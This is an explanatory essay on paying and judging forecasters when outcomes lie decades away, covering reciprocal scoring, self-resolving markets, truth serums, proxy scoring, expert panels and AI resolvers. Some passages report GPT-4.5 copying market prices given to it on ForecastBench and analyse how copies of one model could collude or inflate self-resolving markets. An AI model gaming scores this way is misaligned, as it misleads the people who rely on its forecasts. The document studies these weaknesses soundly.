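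If the other team is large and honest but its members don't share their evidence, its median will be 80% if L is going to happen and 20% if not. She thinks L has an 80% chance, so she expects a median of 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% and should report that. Members of the other team can reason the same way, so she should expect them to say 68% or 32%, which lowers her best answer to 61%. Another round of reasoning lowers it to 56%. If everyone cares only about the prize, the process ends with everyone reporting 50%, and the forecasts no longer reflect anyone's evidence.

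Karger and colleagues have a model in which this does not happen. Each forecaster receives a noisy but unbiased signal of the true answer and cares a little about being right, with weight α, as well as about matching the others, with weight π. Her best forecast is then:

(α × her estimate of the truth + π × her estimate of the others' average) / (α + π)

Both estimates equal her own signal, so she reports it. They are equal only because the model assumes forecasters have no shared starting point. When they do share one, as in the example above, she expects the others to be closer to it than she is, so the prize gives her a reason to shift her report towards it, though she shifts it less if she strongly wants to be right.

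The paper's practical remedy is to use large teams whose members share what they find. Suppose a forecaster has read an article in an uncommon language, and each of the other team's fifty members has an independent 10% chance of finding it. The chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%, so she should use it. But with teams of twelve, as in the COVID-19 study, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9¹², or 28%. If each person's chance of finding the article is only 2%, even a team of fifty misses it 36% of the time. Whoever finds it must also persuade most of the team, because otherwise the median hardly moves.

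Sharing evidence helps considerably. If the other team's ten members pool ten independent pieces of evidence, they will usually be nearly certain of the right answer. The forecaster who puts the probability at 80% then expects that team's median to be about 78%, so reporting her true belief barely worsens her expected score.

### Self-resolving prediction markets

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, build a payment rule on the same idea, that a sufficiently well-informed forecaster can stand in for the truth. Forecasters arrive one at a time, see all the earlier forecasts and give their own. After each forecast the market closes with a small fixed probability. The last forecast then becomes the reference, and everyone except the last few people receives

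r × ln(q/q₀) + (1 − r) × ln((1 − q)/(1 − q₀))

where q₀ is the forecast she found, q is her own and r is the final one. If she moves the market from 50% to 80% and it ends at 90%, she earns 0.33. If it ends at 30%, she loses 0.50. The last few forecasters receive a flat fee because too little new information arrives after them to judge them by. Nobody knows in advance who they will be, so everyone has a reason to make an effort.

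The later forecasters see her report, which changes her incentives. In reciprocal scoring she was tempted to drift towards the shared starting point. Here she may want to exaggerate, because confident agreement earns more than uncertain agreement and her report can pull later forecasts towards it. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that both temptations disappear once the final forecaster has enough independent information that the earlier one lacked. They also show that if everybody repeats the same number, everybody earns zero, which is less than they would earn by forecasting honestly.

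The proof assumes that everyone is perfectly rational and indifferent to risk, starts from the same prior beliefs, and knows this about everyone else. It also assumes that each forecaster's evidence is independent of the others' once the true outcome is known, and is neither negligible nor overwhelming. Independence is the hardest assumption to accept for a distant question. Epidemiologists who forecast deaths in 2046 will rely on many of the same surveillance reports, so adding ten more epidemiologists may add much less than ten independent pieces of evidence. Srinivasan and colleagues call for empirical tests of their design.

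The case for an ordinary market that pays out at its own closing price is much weaker. *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024), a review, describes a 2019 market on whether scientific findings would replicate. The replications took far longer than planned, so the organisers paid out on the final prices, which later proved to have predicted 75% of the results correctly. According to the review, this accuracy is not evidence for self-resolution, because the traders thought that real replications would decide their bets. If they had known that the final prices would decide them, they would have needed only to guess what later traders would pay, as in a bubble.

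### Truth serums

Bayesian truth serum, which Drazen Prelec proposed in 2004, rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Each person gives her own answer and estimates what percentage of others will give each answer. Suppose 30% of epidemiologists say that programme A will work, and the typical prediction was 20%. A "yes" scores ln(0.30/0.20) = 0.41. A "no" scores ln(0.70/0.80) = −0.13, because 70% gave that answer and the typical prediction was 80%. A second score rewards accurate predictions of the percentages.

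The rule works because a person's own opinion gives her some evidence about what others think. Someone who believes in programme A should expect more believers than a doubter does, so she should think "yes" will probably be more common than the group predicts. The rule requires many respondents who share the same prior beliefs and draw the same conclusions from the same evidence.

Unlike reciprocal scoring, the Bayesian truth serum can reward forecasters for honestly reporting a minority opinion. But an honest opinion can still be wrong. If epidemiologists have been misled by the same flawed trial, the method will elicit the mistaken conclusions they drew from it.

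Tereick adapts a later version of the serum, by Goran Radanovic and Boi Faltings, to pay for forecasts of L given S, which the early result cannot test. For each forecaster, the organiser picks two others at random and notes which of them gave a forecast of S closer to the forecaster's own. If that person's forecast of L given S is not also the closer of the two, the forecaster pays a penalty.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives S a 50% chance, and L a 60% chance if S happens. A second forecaster answers 55% and 58% to the same two questions, and a third answers 30% and 35%. The second forecaster is closer to her on both, so she gets no penalty. If she had carelessly answered 40% for L, the third forecaster would have been closer to her on that question, and she would have been penalized.

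The scheme assumes that S, L and what each forecaster knows all depend on some underlying fact, such as how fast bacteria can evolve resistance. People who know similar things about that fact should then give similar answers to both questions. The scheme can fail when forecasters agree about S but disagree about how S affects L. The person whose answer on S is closest to a forecaster's may then disagree with her about L, and the scheme penalizes her for answering honestly.

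### Scoring against the crowd

Proxy scoring, which Jens Witkowski and colleagues set out in 2017, is simpler to run. The organiser takes an ordinary scoring rule and replaces the outcome with a combined forecast from a large group. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who reports p when the crowd's forecast is m has an error of (p − m)². If the crowd's probability is correct, her expected Brier score against the real outcome is higher by m(1 − m). This difference is the same for every forecaster, so proxy scoring ranks them in the same order as outcomes would on average. A forecaster minimises her expected error by reporting the probability she believes if she expects the crowd's forecast to equal it on average.

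*ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025), a test of how well AI models forecast, uses this method for questions that are still open. About half of its questions come from betting and forecasting websites. It scores each forecast on an open question by its squared distance from the website's crowd forecast on the previous day, then replaces the crowd forecast with the actual outcome when the question resolves. The provisional score is a reasonable estimate of the final one because crowd forecasts tend towards the truth as the deadline approaches.

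A forecaster can have a worse provisional score than a rival and a better final one. Suppose the crowd gives an event a 10% chance and a forecaster gives it 30%. While the question is open, her error against the crowd is 0.04, and someone who copies the crowd has an error of zero. If the event happens, her Brier score is 0.49 and the copier's is 0.81. On a question about next month, the outcome soon corrects the provisional ranking. On a question about 2046, that ranking would stand for twenty years, and for most of that time the crowd would have little new evidence to make its forecast more accurate.

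*How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, October 2025) reported that GPT-4.5, then the top-ranked model, had largely copied the market forecasts included in its instructions. Its answers had a correlation of 0.994 with those forecasts, and 26 of 122 were identical. The benchmark's tournament ranking now subtracts the market's squared error on each resolved question, so a forecaster has to beat the market to get credit.

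Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, used this adjustment to compare 527 entries with the market price on the day their forecasts were due. 442 did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after a correction for running so many tests. Dominus also found that ForecastBench's own baseline models, which have no search tools, scored 51.5 without the market price and 68.1 with it, on an index where always answering 50% scores 50. Submitting the market price itself would have scored about 71.

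These figures are good evidence for proxy scoring on short-range questions. If hardly anyone beats the crowd, the people furthest from it are mostly the worst forecasters, but the method is much less useful for finding the best ones. On the 57 market questions from July 2024 that have resolved, the superforecasters' median forecast had a Brier score of 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market. Before those questions resolved, proxy scoring would have ranked someone who copied the crowd above the superforecasters, because the superforecasters had disagreed with it.

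### Finding good forecasters early

Organisers also use such scores to decide whom to recruit. According to Telling the Future, scoring people against a crowd forecast, or asking them to predict it, identifies good forecasters almost as well as scoring them against outcomes. The organiser doesn't have to wait for questions to resolve, but usually needs a large set of forecasts for comparison.

The forecasting proficiency test, from a Forecasting Research Institute team led by Mark Himmelstein, removes that second requirement by comparing new forecasts with standardised older ones. The full test predicts more than 60% of the variation in how well people forecast elsewhere, but it includes real forecasting questions that take a month or more to resolve. Tasks that can be scored immediately, such as extending a pattern or updating a probability on new information, predict about 40%. The test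 is better at identifying the worst forecasters than the best.

All of these results concern accuracy on questions that resolve fairly soon. They could help the ministry fill two teams in weeks rather than months, but they don't show that the people it picks will make better forecasts for 2046.

### Collusion and copies of one AI model

The obvious way for human forecasters to cheat is to agree on a number with a friend on the other team. Karger and colleagues propose keeping team membership secret, monitoring how people reason, and either using more than two teams or comparing each forecaster with randomly chosen members of the other teams. These measures make it harder for people to coordinate, but they depend on the assumption that two forecasters who never communicate will not settle on the same arbitrary answer.

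That assumption is doubtful for AI forecasters, which organisers now have good reason to use. The best systems roughly match superforecasters, although the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compares them with human forecasts from 2024. AI forecasters are also cheap enough that the ministry could fill two teams of fifty for every question it has.

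If both teams consist of copies of one model with the same instructions and documents, each copy can predict the other team's median just by answering the question. The copies will score almost perfectly even if the answer is wrong. Private knowledge is no longer a problem, because no copy has any, but their agreement shows only that the model is consistent. If the model tends to settle for a quick search, its copies will all do the same one. The teams can't rely on a conscientious member like Anna from the earlier example, because if one copy is lazy, the others probably are too.

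Self-resolving markets become unreliable for the same reason. Suppose all the copies share one piece of evidence that justifies a forecast of 80%. The first copy earns 0.19 if it moves the market from 50% to 80% and the rest agree, but 0.64 if it moves the market to 99% and the rest follow. Independent evidence from later forecasters would normally pull the price back, but later copies have none to add. If the model's developer trains it on these payments, training will reward whatever habit of overconfidence its copies share, even if the model doesn't intend to inflate the price.

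Models from different developers should do better than copies of one model, but it is hard to know by how much, since they learn from much of the same text. Two competing systems may also rely on the same model, because some of the forecasting systems on ForecastBench combine several models, and at least one company mixes its own with commercially available ones. Giving each copy of a model different documents would create some private evidence, but the copies would still interpret evidence in the same way.

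An organiser can limit these problems by including some forecasters in the reference group who have a reason to care about outcomes, as the superforecasters did in the first study. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger and colleagues recommend attaching a reciprocal question to every long-range question, and trusting reciprocal scores only where they have also predicted measurable outcomes. The ministry could apply this by mixing questions about 2027 into the set about 2046 and paying forecasters for the early ones according to what happens. If two teams of AI models agree closely on the 2027 questions and are both wrong, their agreement about 2046 deserves little weight. If they agree and are right, the ministry has learned that they are good at questions about next year, but it must still judge how far that skill extends to questions about 2046.

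## What happens when a panel of experts decides the answer?

Reciprocal scoring lets the ministry pay its forecasters without anyone ruling on who was right, whereas a resolution panel rules on the answer itself. The ministry could announce today that five epidemiologists will decide in 2046 whether programme A cut deaths by a fifth and what programme B would have done. It would reward advisers for predicting that decision. A panel can answer questions that no event or measurement would settle, but it doesn't shorten the wait.

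### Which questions need a panel

In 2019 a group of forecasting researchers launched the AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a pool of volunteers with technical expertise in AI who would resolve questions for any forecasting project that asked. The founders intended it for four kinds of question: counterfactual, similarity, definition and valuation.

Their counterfactual example is a hypothetical forecast, made in 2000, that by 2020 a program would play the board game Othello better than any human after learning only from games against itself. The methods behind AlphaZero, which mastered chess and Go in this way, would very probably have worked for Othello, but nobody had built the program. The forecast was therefore false as worded, for a reason that had little to do with the state of AI. The founders would instead have experts decide whether someone who tried it with 2020 technology and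 a stated budget would have succeeded.

Similarity questions arise when people stop using a measure. If researchers move to a new version of the video game Dota 2, somebody has to decide how a program's results on it compare with an earlier program's results on the old version. Definition questions depend on the meaning of a term, such as how many hints a designer can build into a program's rewards while the program still counts as learning from first principles. Valuation questions require an assessment, such as how plausible a research programme will seem to a particular evaluator in three years.

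The ministry has questions of all four kinds. It wants to know what B would have done, how to compare deaths if hospitals change their tests, which deaths count as attributable to resistance, and whether A was worth the money.

A panel is most useful when it will know more than the forecasters did. By 2046 the epidemiologists will have twenty years of hospital data and perhaps evidence from countries that chose B, though they won't have seen B tried in their own country. If the ministry instead asked them how likely resistance was to cause a catastrophe by 2100, they might know little more than the forecasters, and their verdict would itself be a forecast.

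For valuation questions, the founders also wanted evaluators whose opinions would be easier to predict by studying the subject than by researching the evaluator, so that forecasters would spend their time on the subject.

### Questions that rest on named people

Forecasting studies already depend on such verdicts. For example, one question in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament depends on Nick Bostrom's ruling on artificial general intelligence (AGI). The other questions in the table come from the appendix of the conditional trees study by McCaslin and colleagues. Some questions resolve on the verdict alone, while in others the verdict is one required condition or one of several ways to reach a Yes.

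| Judge | What the judge has to say |
|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom | AGI exists |
| Joe Carlsmith, who writes on AI risk | He is at least 90% confident that an AI exists that meets his definition of advanced, planning and strategically aware |
| Chris Olah, who studies the inner workings of AI models, or a panel he nominates | Progress in that field has been at or above the 80th percentile of expectations |
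| Leaders of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation | Progress in the same field has reached the 90th percentile of what they expected in 2022 |
| Virologists and synthetic biologists | Within 70 years people will probably be able to create a pathogen that could threaten human extinction (60% must agree), for under $5 million (30% must agree) |
| A panel of experts | After an AI disaster, the world's response cut the chance of another within three years by less than 10% |

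If Carlsmith is unavailable, a panel nominated by people who were Open Philanthropy researchers in 2022 will decide his question. The 90% threshold makes the answer depend on how cautious he is, since the question would stay at No if he thought an AI was 85% likely to qualify. The Redwood leaders would be grading progress in their own field. The virologists' verdict is due by 2030 but concerns the following 70 years, so that question resolves early only because their long-range forecast decides it.

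Superforecasters rated the question in the last row the most informative in the study. Its judges would have to estimate, as a percentage, the difference between what happened with the actual response and what would have happened if nobody had responded. Different panels could easily reach different answers.

Bostrom's question shows how much the choice of judge can affect a forecast. Hadshar, who wrote up the tournament's AI forecasts with the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that he will affirm AGI by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100. AI experts gave 46% and 87%, though only five of them answered. Bostrom would turn 127 in 2100, so someone else will almost certainly have to judge the later question. A survey after the tournament asked about AGI by 2070, defined as cheap AI that can fully substitute for human labour or that has equally profound effects.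 Superforecasters gave this 13% and AI experts 20%, well below their 2050 figures for Bostrom, even though the deadline was twenty years later. The respondents only partly overlapped, and the later survey offered no rewards for accuracy. Even so, the gap suggests that forecasters expected Bostrom to say yes some time before AI met the survey's definition.

### Rules and principles

A question writer can try to settle hard cases in advance or leave them to the judge. Manheim, in *Systematizing Epistemics*, compares this choice to one in accounting. American accounting relies mostly on detailed rules, while international standards rely more on general principles such as consistency and good faith. Suppose a company ends its financial year on 18 December to keep a large loss on 23 December out of that year's accounts. Its accountants have clearly violated a principle of honest reporting, but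 under a system of rules they have done wrong only if a rule fixes the year-end date. Clever accountants keep finding gaps in the rules, so the rule-makers have to keep adding more.

According to Manheim, rules require less trust in the person who applies them and make the result easier to predict. A speed camera, for example, can enforce a speed limit because it only has to check one number, but it can't enforce a ban on unsafe driving.

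Manheim argues that forecasters usually want clear rules, while readers want the answer to match what the question was meant to ask. If the criteria count confirmed cases, a question about how many people caught COVID-19 in the first half of 2020 can become a question about how quickly governments produced tests. Forecasters who noticed this could still make good predictions, but readers who wanted to know about infections would be misled.

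A commenter on the post replied that following Manheim's own principles, such as fixing the resolution method beforehand, mostly requires rules. They also thought that uncertainty about how a question will resolve does more harm than an occasional verdict that follows the question's wording but misses its intent. They had grown less comfortable with the betting site Polymarket after it, in their view, changed the criteria for a market on the US election.

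Manheim then argued more narrowly that intent should decide between readings when the wording is ambiguous, but should not override clear wording. This is a sensible compromise, but people also disagree about which wording is clear. The commenter recalled a question that seemed unambiguous to the commenter and the question's author but not to another forecaster. The compromise also conflicts with an example in the original post. If the criteria name a data source that later stops updating and recommends a replacement, Manheim would use the replacement, even though the wording clearly names the old source.

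When the forecasting group Samotsvety (2023) estimated when AGI would arrive, it based its definition on a demanding version of the Turing test, in which judges try to tell an AI from humans. The group recognised that judges might still be able to identify an AI long after it had become enormously valuable, so it told its forecasters to follow the spirit of the definition rather than its exact wording. That can work for a few colleagues who want an estimate, but when strangers have money at stake, each side has a reason to argue that the spirit of the question favours its own bet.

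Over twenty years, however, something is likely to happen that a purely rule-based question doesn't cover, because no question writer in 2026 can list everything that might happen to the question's data sources by 2046. The ministry would do best to write rules for the problems it can foresee, state in a sentence what it wants to learn, and name the people who will decide the remaining cases.

### Predicting a judge who makes mistakes

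A forecaster paid according to a panel's verdict should predict the verdict, including the panel's possible mistakes. Suppose an event has a 5% chance of happening, and the panel gets the answer wrong 5% of the time whether or not it happens. The panel will correctly say yes in 4.75% of cases (0.05 × 0.95) and wrongly say yes in another 4.75% (0.95 × 0.05). Half of its yes verdicts will be wrong, and the forecaster should predict a 9.5% chance of a yes verdict.

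In general, if the event has probability p and the panel's error rate is e, the probability of a yes verdict is

v = p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e

The table shows how the result depends on both numbers.

| Chance of the event | Panel's error rate | Right forecast of the verdict | Share of yes verdicts that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 50% | 5% |
| 5% | 5% | 9.5% | 50% |
| 5% | 1% | 5.9% | 16% |
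| 0.1% | 1% | 1.1% | 91% |

When an event is very unlikely, even a careful panel's yes verdicts are mostly mistakes, so a forecast of the verdict mainly reflects how often the panel errs. A reader who knows the panel's error rate, e, can convert the forecast probability of a yes verdict, v, into the probability of the event, p = (v − e)/(1 − 2e). With a 5% error rate, a 9.5% chance of a yes verdict implies a 5% chance of the event. But readers seldom know the error rate, and it may differ depending on whether the event happened. A panel that says yes only when the evidence is overwhelming will miss more real events and raise fewer false alarms.

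A forecaster who ignores the panel's mistakes and reports 5% instead of 9.5% worsens her expected Brier score by only 0.002. Some forecasters will make the adjustment and others won't bother, so the combined forecast may fall between the chance that the event happens and the chance that the panel says it happened.

Adding judges helps if they make different mistakes. If three judges each err 5% of the time, independently of one another, their majority verdict will be wrong only 0.7% of the time. For an event with a 5% chance of happening, the right forecast of a yes verdict is then 5.7%, and about one yes verdict in eight is wrong.

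### Auditing a random sample

Careful verdicts take experts a long time, so a panel can't judge every question an organiser might ask. Ozzie Gooen, a forecasting researcher, proposed a way round this called prediction-augmented evaluation. In his example, a trusted reviewer named Samantha scores research papers from 1 to 10 but can read only a fraction of them. Over a month, other people predict her score for each of 100 papers. The organiser then picks ten of the papers at random for Samantha to review and scores the predictions against her verdicts. For the other 90, readers can use the predictions in place of her scores.

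When a panel can judge only some of the questions, the payments on those have to be larger to make up for the rest. Suppose the ministry has 200 questions and would pay up to $10 for an accurate forecast on each if the panel could judge them all. The panel has time for only ten, so each question has a 5% chance of being judged. If the ministry pays 20 times as much on those ten, up to $200 each, and nothing on the rest, any given forecast has the same expected reward as before, at most 0.05 × $200 = $10. Multiplying a proper scoring rule by a positive constant leaves it proper, so a forecaster who cares about her expected reward should still report what she believes. Since she can't tell which questions the panel will judge, she has the same reason to work on each of them.

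The forecaster's actual pay becomes less predictable. Someone who answers a single question will earn nothing 95% of the time, which may put off forecasters who dislike risk. Luck matters much less for someone who answers 200 questions. But the panel can spend twenty times as long on each question it judges.

Gooen also considers letting the judge pick the most questionable predictions. This would probably catch more errors per hour of work, but forecasters might then concentrate on the questions they expected the judge to choose. A random draw also lets the ministry estimate how reliable the unchecked answers are, though only roughly with a sample of ten. If the panel upheld all ten yes-or-no answers, as many as a quarter of all 200 could still be wrong.

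Auditing reduces the cost of a verdict but not the delay. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that historians of science evaluate a small random share of papers about thirty years after publication. Until then, traders could bet on how the historians would rank each paper, and sell their bets if they didn't want to wait.

The panel also has to decide how much new research to do. Gooen argues in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* that the panel needs little evidence beyond what the forecasters have already found. If their forecasts are calibrated, extra evidence may raise or lower the panel's estimate, but on average the estimate will stay where the forecasters put it. For the forecasters, more research by the panel only makes their pay more random. Gooen would therefore have the panel check that the forecasts are calibrated rather than try to outperform them.

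This fairly describes what forecasters should want, but the ministry needs more from a panel. Judges who look only at the forecasters' evidence will tend to repeat any mistake the forecasters share. It is also hard to check whether forecasts are calibrated without some verdicts based on independent evidence. Random audits make such verdicts practical, because the panel has to investigate only a few questions thoroughly.

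### Predicting one researcher's verdicts

*Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* describes an experiment that tried the method on claims about history. The judge was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for checking the claims in popular and scholarly books. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialisation in western Europe. One was that, before the Industrial Revolution, Britain's legal climate was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's.

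Van Nostrand spent three minutes on each of ten claims and recorded a first estimate of how likely it was to be true. Forecasters then predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research, assigning a probability to each possible answer and explaining their reasoning in comments. The organisers paid them according to how much they improved on the group's combined forecast. Nobody knew which claims she would research, because the organisers drew eight of the ten at random. She spent six hours researching those eight.

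Nineteen forecasters recruited through forecasting sites and the effective altruism movement predicted Van Nostrand's verdicts well. Their combined forecast scored about as well as giving a 70% chance to an event that then happens. Her own three-minute estimates and the forecasts of a second group, recruited from a website for paid online tasks, both scored about as badly as giving such an event a 5% chance. The second group had less time and did not know who the judge was.

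Counting everyone's time, the nineteen forecasters in this trial cost about 20% more per question than Van Nostrand did, and each dollar spent on them reduced uncertainty 72% as much as a dollar spent on her. Most of the improvement came from the first two forecasts on each claim, so a smaller group might have been better value. But the first person to answer was often one of the best forecasters, so it's hard to say how small the group could be.

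Van Nostrand's answers changed little when she researched two of the claims for another three hours each and reconsidered the others a week later. But the forecasters may have influenced her. Before reaching a verdict, she read their comments with the opinions removed but the sources and models left in, so the people predicting her answer had chosen some of her evidence. She later saw their full comments and forecasts and did not change any verdict.

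These results are suggestive at best because they cover only eight claims. The organisers also audited 80% of the claims, so the results are little guide to how hard people would work if the chance of a check were 5%. The experiment showed that a group could predict the verdicts of Van Nostrand, a careful researcher, but it didn't test whether she was right about eighteenth-century law.

The organisers suggest asking forecasters for their own opinions as well as their predictions of the judge's verdicts. Someone who predicts her verdicts accurately but disagrees with one may know something she doesn't. Asking for both would also help the ministry separate what forecasters believe about deaths from what they believe about the panel.

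### How often experts disagree

Clinical trials provide evidence of how much a verdict depends on who gives it, because in many of them a central committee checks the treating doctors' diagnoses. PURSUIT, a 1990s trial of the drug eptifibatide, enrolled 10,948 people with severe chest pain or a mild heart attack. In 20% of some 5,000 suspected cases, the committee and the treating doctors disagreed about whether the patient had had a new heart attack.

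The committee found that 14.2% of patients on the drug died or had a heart attack within 30 days, compared with 15.7% on placebo. The local doctors put the figures at about 8% and 10%. Both sets of verdicts favoured the drug, but a forecast of 14% for the drug group would have been right according to the committee and about six percentage points too high according to the doctors.

A 2016 Cochrane review of 47 trials found that treatment effects were on average the same whichever group judged the outcomes. Similar mistakes in both arms of a trial often have little effect on the comparison between them. The ministry could benefit from this if it randomly assigned districts to programmes and the judges didn't know which district had which. A single national question has no comparison group, so nothing offsets a mistaken verdict.

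Experts agree less when they have to judge quality. In 2014 the organisers of NIPS, a leading AI conference, had two separate committees review the same 166 papers. The committees disagreed about whether to accept 43 of them, or 26%. Each committee accepted about 22% of the papers, and accepting that share at random would have produced disagreement on about 35%. Each committee rejected more than half of the papers that the other accepted.

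If we assume each committee makes independent mistakes about a correct answer, disagreement on 26% of papers implies an error rate of about 15%. If a panel with that error rate judged whether events with a 5% chance had happened, it would say yes about 19% of the time, and more than three-quarters of those verdicts would be wrong. Many of the ministry's questions should be easier to judge than the merit of a research paper, but "was programme A worth the money?" may not be. The ministry could check how reliable its panels are by giving a few questions to two panels that don't communicate. How often they disagree would give only a minimum estimate of their unreliability, because it wouldn't reveal mistakes that both panels make.

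### Verdicts with money at stake

When a Polymarket question is due, anyone can propose an answer. If others dispute it, holders of a cryptocurrency token called UMA vote on the answer. Voters who side with the majority earn a reward, and those who don't lose a little of their stake. Each voter therefore has a reason to predict how the others will vote, as in reciprocal scoring. Voters may also have bets of their own on the question.

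One such vote was about who had won Venezuela's presidential election of July 2024, on which traders had bet about $6 million. The market's rules named official information from Venezuela as the primary source but also allowed a consensus of credible reporting. The electoral council declared Nicolás Maduro the winner without publishing detailed results. The opposition published tally sheets from most of the voting machines, which showed that its candidate, Edmundo González, had won by a wide margin.

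The token holders chose González. Maduro stayed in office, and people who had bet on him complained that the token holders had ignored the market's primary source. The verdict was probably right about who received more votes. But the rules did not make clear whether that was the question, or what to do if the two sources conflicted. After the official announcement, a trader could be certain who had received more votes and still lose money by misjudging how the token holders would read the rules.

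In March 2025 the token holders ruled that Ukraine had agreed to a minerals deal with the United States, although the two governments had not yet signed one. Polymarket told users that the ruling went against its own guidance but did not refund those who had lost money.

Much larger sums depended on a panel in the agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI. For years, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were due to end if OpenAI achieved AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the companies' attempts to define AGI. OpenAI's charter uses a general description, "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". According to documents reported by The Information, a 2023 agreement replaced this with a financial threshold, under which OpenAI would achieve AGI once it had systems able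 to generate about $100 billion in profits. That threshold is easier to check, but it measures earning power, which is weak evidence of how general a system's abilities are.

In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that if OpenAI declared AGI, a panel of independent experts would have to verify the claim (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel did so. Microsoft would keep its rights to confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, and its rights to models and products until 2032 in any case. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from an early verdict and Microsoft from a late one. The announcement did not name the experts or the standard they would apply. Because the panel would rule only after OpenAI declared AGI, anyone forecasting its verdict would also have had to predict when OpenAI would make that declaration.

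The clause appears to have lasted only six months in that form. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for determining it had not changed. On 27 April Microsoft (2026) announced new terms, under which OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a publication that follows the company, conclude that the AGI clause is gone.

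They are almost certainly right about the payments. For the revenue share, the companies have replaced the experts' judgement with a date and a cap, so they can tell when the payments stop without agreeing on whether AGI exists. The announcement mentions neither AGI nor the panel, so it is unclear whether a verdict could still affect Microsoft's rights to research methods.

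## Can an AI model, present or future, decide the answer?

A panel of epidemiologists in 2046 would be slow and expensive, and the people the ministry names today may no longer be available. An AI resolver, a model that searches for evidence and decides the answer, is cheap enough to use on every question. Organisers already use such models to resolve questions about recent events, and some forecasting researchers want to leave harder questions to stronger future models.

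### Looking up what happened

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, describe a system that writes forecasting questions and resolves them months later. They work at FutureSearch, a company that sells AI forecasts. In autumn 2025 the system's AI agents, which could search the web, read 2,500 news articles and company analyses and drafted 14,073 questions about the last months of the year. Other agents rated each question for quality, ambiguity and whether an agent could resolve it. The system kept only questions with the best rating on all three and removed duplicates, which left 1,499.

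In January 2026, three agents running Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked for the answer to each question. They disagreed on 131 questions, and a fourth agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 decided those. The system resolved 436 questions Yes and 1,058 No. It annulled the other five, declaring that they had no valid answer.

To estimate accuracy, the researchers paid an expert forecaster to resolve 100 randomly chosen questions by hand, which took 13 minutes each on average. The system had given the wrong answer to two of them and had answered another two that it should have annulled. That implies an error rate of about 5%, though the sample is small enough that the rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 9.8%. This is a good result for a system that works without human help, but other agents had selected these questions as easy for an agent to resolve. As with a human panel, a 5% error rate also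 makes about half the Yes verdicts wrong when only 5% of the events happen.

The agents had trouble with search forms, pages that load data only after a click, and long PDF documents. They could usually get around these problems because most facts of interest appear on several websites. The hardest task was establishing that something had not happened. A lack of news reports is good evidence that the United States did not attack Greenland, since everyone would have heard about an attack, but it is weak evidence that the US Treasury did not add five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got the Treasury question wrong. Many of the ministry's questions are also about events that could go unreported, such as whether any region quietly stopped testing for resistance.

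The Gemini agents also guessed when they should have declined to answer. On their own they would have annulled none of the 1,499 questions, although the expert thought that three of the 100 in the sample had no valid answer, one of them because a government shutdown had stopped the data collection. The agents tended to accept the snippets on a search page without checking whether the resolution criteria allowed the source. A question about 2046 is far more likely than a three-month question to lose its data source, so a resolver that guesses when it should annul would be a poor choice for it.

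Verdicts also depended on the instructions. Two of the three Gemini agents had identical instructions and disagreed with each other on 70 questions. Each disagreed with the third, whose instructions were worded differently, on about 100. One question was whether the US transport department would list new road-safety grants on its website within a certain period. Gemini based its ruling on the page's "last updated" date, which fell within the period. Depending on its instructions, Claude either replied that nobody could verify the answer or found archived copies of the page from the right dates.

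Gemini 3 Pro, which resolved these questions, was also the most accurate forecaster on them, with a Brier score of 0.134 compared with 0.149 for GPT-5. Its lead probably isn't the result of the same misconceptions affecting both its forecasts and its verdicts. If 2% of the verdicts are wrong, correcting them would close the gap only if Gemini's forecasts on those questions had given the wrong answer 37.5 percentage points more probability than GPT-5's did. But the check of the verdicts was small enough that as many as 7% could be wrong, in which case a difference of 11 points would be enough.

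### Voting and debate between models

An organiser could try to remove such errors by asking several models. In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Kota (2026) gave three fairly small models the same search results for 1,189 questions from Kalshi, a betting exchange, and compared their answers with the exchange's rulings. Answering No to every question would have been right 59% of the time. The best single model was right 82.4% of the time, and a vote weighted by each model's confidence was right 83.4% of the time.

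If three models were each right 82% of the time and made their mistakes independently, their majority would be right 91% of the time. The actual majority vote improved accuracy by only one percentage point because the models tended to fail on the same questions, with a correlation between two models' errors of 0.53 to 0.69.

Letting the models read one another's reasoning and revise their answers reduced accuracy to about 76%, worse than any of the three alone. Kota attributes this to confident but wrong models persuading models that had been right. The result suggests that the ministry should collect its AI judges' verdicts before letting them confer. It isn't direct evidence against using debate to supervise AI, because a separate judge decides those debates.

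Agreement was more useful for deciding which answers to trust. On the 47% of questions where all three models gave the same answer with high confidence, they were right 97.9% of the time. This implies that the weighted vote was right only about 71% of the time on the rest, which Kota would send to people. Accuracy also varied by subject, from above 92% for sports and finance to below 67% for cryptocurrency and companies. Stronger models that run their own searches would do better, as the FutureSearch agents did, but they may still get the same hard questions wrong.

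### When the facts are known and the answer is not

Some questions stay open after everyone has seen the evidence. In 2025 traders on Polymarket bet over $200 million on whether President Zelenskyy of Ukraine would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and several news outlets called it a suit. The token holders who settle Polymarket's disputes ruled No.

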